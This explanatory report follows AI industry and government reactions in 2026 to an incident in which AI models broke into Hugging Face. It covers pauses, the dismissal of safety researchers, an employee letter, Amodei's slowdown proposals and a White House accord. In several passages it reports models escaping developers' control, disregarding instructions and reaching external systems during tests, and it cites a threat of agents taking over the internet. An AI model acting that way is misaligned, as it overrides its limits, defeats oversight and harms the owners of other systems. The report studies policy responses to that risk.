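Google DeepMind did not visibly slow down. It released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In late October it made another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users. Limiting access can be a safety measure, but nothing connects this restriction to the events at OpenAI, and companies also limit access when they are short of computing power or want to introduce a product in stages.

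SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has not announced a pause either. Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but executives can do that without changing their own companies' schedules.

News reports on the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention any Chinese developer that also paused. Chinese companies may have had less to suspend. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so in July a Chinese developer may not have had a model capable of a similar attack. That reason will not apply for long if OpenAI is right that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon reach comparable abilities. Even if Chinese companies did slow down, caution might not be the cause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought they had begun to fall behind because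 American developers had made their models harder to copy.

There is no public evidence that any of OpenAI's main competitors suspended comparable work within a month of OpenAI's disclosure. However, a lack of announcements is weaker evidence of inaction for AI companies than for car makers. Even Nvidia's pause in 2018 went unreported for about a week, and a halted training run is much harder for outsiders to see. Google or Meta may have tightened internal tests without telling anyone.

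### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

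The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect details of its models, particularly those that would help an attacker. The dispute still matters for the reforms OpenAI had announced since July, because METR was one of the two organisations it had chosen to review the break-in. Clearer rules for raising concerns will help only if employees feel safe using them. At Peach Bottom, the NRC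 closed the plant only after engineers there spoke up.

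## Whether AI companies could agree on shared limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own to make the changes that followed July, and a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Between late July and the end of September, employees, chief executives and finally the White House tried to get the leading developers to act together. They produced one signed document, which sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

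### The employees' letter of 28 July

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people could learn to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

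The letter's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August it had 1,324 names (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

Support for the open letter varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays a count from the first evening of 546 supporters at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI, and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Those were roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of their workforces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees of SpaceXAI were conspicuously missing.

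The break-in probably won the letter support, but it did not create the demand. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It said its Claude models were already writing more than 80 percent of its code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had also complained that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. The letter raises the same concern and never mentions Hugging Face.

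Still, some people changed their minds because of the break-in. Thezvi had thought it premature to force companies to slow down "until the hack of HuggingFace". Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a campaign group, guessed that for many signatories the break-in was one of several things adding to a general unease. This fits Birkland's view that a focusing event can speed up an existing trend.

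It is also unclear how much of a role employees had in creating the letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and let others take the lead, partly to avoid antitrust trouble. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which supports part of this theory. If the companies helped create the letter, it is better evidence of what their managers wanted from Washington than of a revolt by their staff.

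### What Nvidia and Meta wanted instead

Some companies instead concluded from the break-in that the danger was defenders having too little access to powerful AI. While under attack, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. In response, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

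Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already argued on 24 July that open models, which anyone can download and modify, help American developers and security teams. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in support of this view. OpenAI therefore supported both causes within a week. Anthropic did not sign the letter on open models.

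Meta's leaders were divided. On the day its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zuckerberg wanted to give as many people as possible their own "personal superintelligence" so that a few companies and governments could not control the future.

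In their July statements, as these reports describe them, neither Huang nor Zuckerberg explicitly rejected a coordinated slowdown. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that Huang dissented from the chief executives' September call, but does not quote him. Zuckerberg was not among the four executives who led that call. The case that Nvidia and Meta opposed a slowdown therefore rests mainly on what they supported instead.

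Nvidia and Meta had commercial reasons to oppose an agreed slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so slower development could mean fewer orders. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had favoured an industry-wide pause in self-driving tests after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but that pause cost Nvidia little. Meta wants to spread AI widely, which is hard to combine with a controlled pace because a company cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

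### A resignation and a call from the top

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying of both companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

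In his opening lines, Coxon blames the race between the companies and does not mention Hugging Face. The break-in may have contributed to his decision to resign or made the public more willing to listen, but there is no direct evidence that it caused his resignation.

Four days later, Amodei published the essay that called for slower progress. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), it appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work.

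The July incident's influence is clearest here, because Amodei named it as one of two things that changed his mind. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as likely to disregard its instructions, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every leading developer to "act as if OAI-HF [the July incident] had happened to them". His other reason was AI's growing role in building its successors, which would have worried him even without the break-in.

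The timing had other causes too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The nuclear utilities had a similar motive when they founded INPO. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) places the executives' agreement after Coxon's resignation, though Amodei may well have begun writing a 3,800-word essay before the resignation.

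Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two would be valuable because researchers could study those problems in existing models. This answers a common objection to slowing down, that nobody would know how to use the time, but researchers might still not solve the problems before the time ran out.

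### Why endorsing a slowdown is easier than agreeing on one

If each company would be willing to slow down once it was sure that its competitors were doing the same, evaluators who could confirm this would be enough, and Amodei's plan would be right to start with them. But if each company would rather keep going while the others slow down, evaluators could only document the cheating, and an agreement would also need penalties. The statements of 12 September don't show which is true, because a company would have reason to express support in either case.

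David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's bending of regulation to its own advantage. The challenge was partly fair, because nothing prevented a company from slowing down. But Sacks ignored the companies' central argument that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

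Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers would overtake them. He estimated that this lead is seldom longer than a year, but he hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He could get that much time only if China also slowed down or the lead grew, which helps explain why he wanted both tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China and negotiations with it.

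Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a limit on how quickly AI may improve itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each country keep its deterrent. But a training run is much harder to see from outside than missile silos, which satellites could count. In November, Amodei welcomed a White House step towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much more modest agreement than any of these.

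**Investors.** Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in its prospectus the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it still had to show them growth.

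When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh. The rise is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders would never tolerate a short delay, because the figure isn't adjusted for the movement of the whole market and Amodei published several other things that day.

By 21 September, the four companies whose leaders had endorsed the call for a slowdown were facing an antitrust lawsuit over it. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the claim that they had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but a company may decide by itself to sell less, so the plaintiffs need to prove there was an agreement. Four endorsements within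 nine hours may look coordinated, but each executive could have posted independently after reading the essay.

Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before improving safety. Both can be right, because a company can tighten its own safeguards without consulting anyone, whereas a joint limit on speed resembles agreements that antitrust law forbids. Slowing down alone is therefore the safest option legally, but it also puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

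A shared body that wrote safety standards would be easier to defend in court than a joint limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but it has no power to punish its members. The most concrete public result of the renewed interest in common standards is a promise six companies made at the White House at the end of September to meet regularly about them.

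### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump had resisted calls for new AI rules. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of control:

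- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
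- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The clause about hacking almost certainly stems from the summer's incidents. By then, three of the six companies had disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests. Anthropic alone had reported four cases, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

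The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may "make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments of 2024 by adding outside auditors and board committees, but it is weaker in one respect: its four layers omit the Seoul promise to stop developing a model that is too risky. They also include no limit on speed, which probably made it easier for Nvidia and Meta to sign. Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needed confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

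The administration was stricter with AI companies than the accord suggests. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Yet that summer the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. It reviewed new models under a voluntary framework that it kept secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Companies therefore already faced an authority that could stop a release under rules that neither they nor the public could read.

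### What the signatories have done since

Nobody outside the companies decides whether they have kept their commitments. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of its board. The provisions do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or show them to the other signatories. INPO keeps its reports secret, but its members' chief executives see one another's ratings.

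Anthropic has taken most of the visible steps. It admitted outside evaluators and, according to Parekh, had moved dozens of technical staff from developing models to safety and security and was moving more than a hundred others, including several of its most senior researchers. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also said it would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. But before the accord existed, Amodei had already promised to admit the evaluators, and he presented the other steps as a first attempt to follow his own proposals for legislation.

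OpenAI published rules in November for reviewing models before training, internal use and release, which roughly match the accord's first two layers. Its board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the company may have needed few changes to meet the fourth layer.

There is no public record of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Nvidia appointing a new auditor or board committee as a result of the accord. They may have done so privately, and two months is a short time to set up an audit. It is also unclear what Nvidia would have to do, since it mainly supplies chips. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether a company is quietly complying or has done nothing.

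### Did development slow down?

The leaders of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all endorsed a slower pace in September, but their companies' releases did not slow. Google kept releasing new models in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since September 2024 the best score had risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI was still holding back Astra on 18 August, so the two releases were at most twelve weeks apart. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen by a little over three points in twelve weeks. A single new model can easily beat or miss a trend by two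 points, but there is no sign of a slowdown in these figures.

The November releases are a poor test of whether the September call had any effect, because companies make their main decisions about a model long before releasing it. After pretraining, they still have to train the model further, test it and prepare safeguards. A model that came out in November had probably finished pretraining before Amodei published his essay. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run should not affect releases until 2027.

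Public releases can mislead outsiders about whether a company has slowed down. If Anthropic withholds new models from the public but uses them in its own research, outsiders will see a pause while the company's next models improve as quickly as before. And if AI is speeding up AI research as much as Amodei believes, progress could exceed the old trend and still be slower than it would have been without restraint.

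A better test would compare when companies start their largest training runs, how much computing power they use, and how soon they use a new model to help develop its successor. Companies rarely publish this information. Evaluators inside all the leading developers could collect it, which is one reason Amodei calls their presence the key step in verifying any agreement.

### Amodei's proposals for binding law

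On 30 November Amodei proposed rules with the legal force and limit on speed that the accord lacked. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside every company. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help improve the next one, and could not go past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. States could still pass stricter laws.

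| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An auditor the company chooses | The government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | INPO staff and specialists from other plants |
| What a company risks if it fails | No stated penalty | A halt to a release or to training | A poor rating, dearer insurance, action by the NRC |
| Limit on the pace of development | None | Yes | None |

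Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks again called them regulatory capture. There is some reason for this suspicion, since the large makers of nonprescription drugs mostly supported rules they already followed.

Amodei's outline fits that pattern only in part. It exempts small developers, and its waiting period is several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. Large drug manufacturers did not ask for rules that went so far beyond their own practice. But Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so that requirement would add little burden. A speed limit could also protect the leading companies if challengers had to wait each time they made a large advance. Tighter export controls would hurt Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's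 sales. The proposals could serve Anthropic's interests and still make AI safer, so the charge of capture does not refute them all, but it is a reason to examine whom each rule favours.

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, made this case against the employees' letter in July. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If they disagreed this way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures could contain machines improving themselves beyond human intelligence. If he is right, waiting 90 days between generations would only delay the disaster.

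Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing that. His disagreement with Soares is therefore mostly about whether safety research can succeed in time. The July break-in doesn't resolve this. It showed that current models can escape their developers' control, but the damage was small and people stopped the models.

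The two objections also conflict politically, because weakening the proposals to satisfy Sacks would confirm Soares's fears, while a complete ban would give Sacks more to oppose. Congress had passed neither by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders want a bill, but that the White House may resist it.
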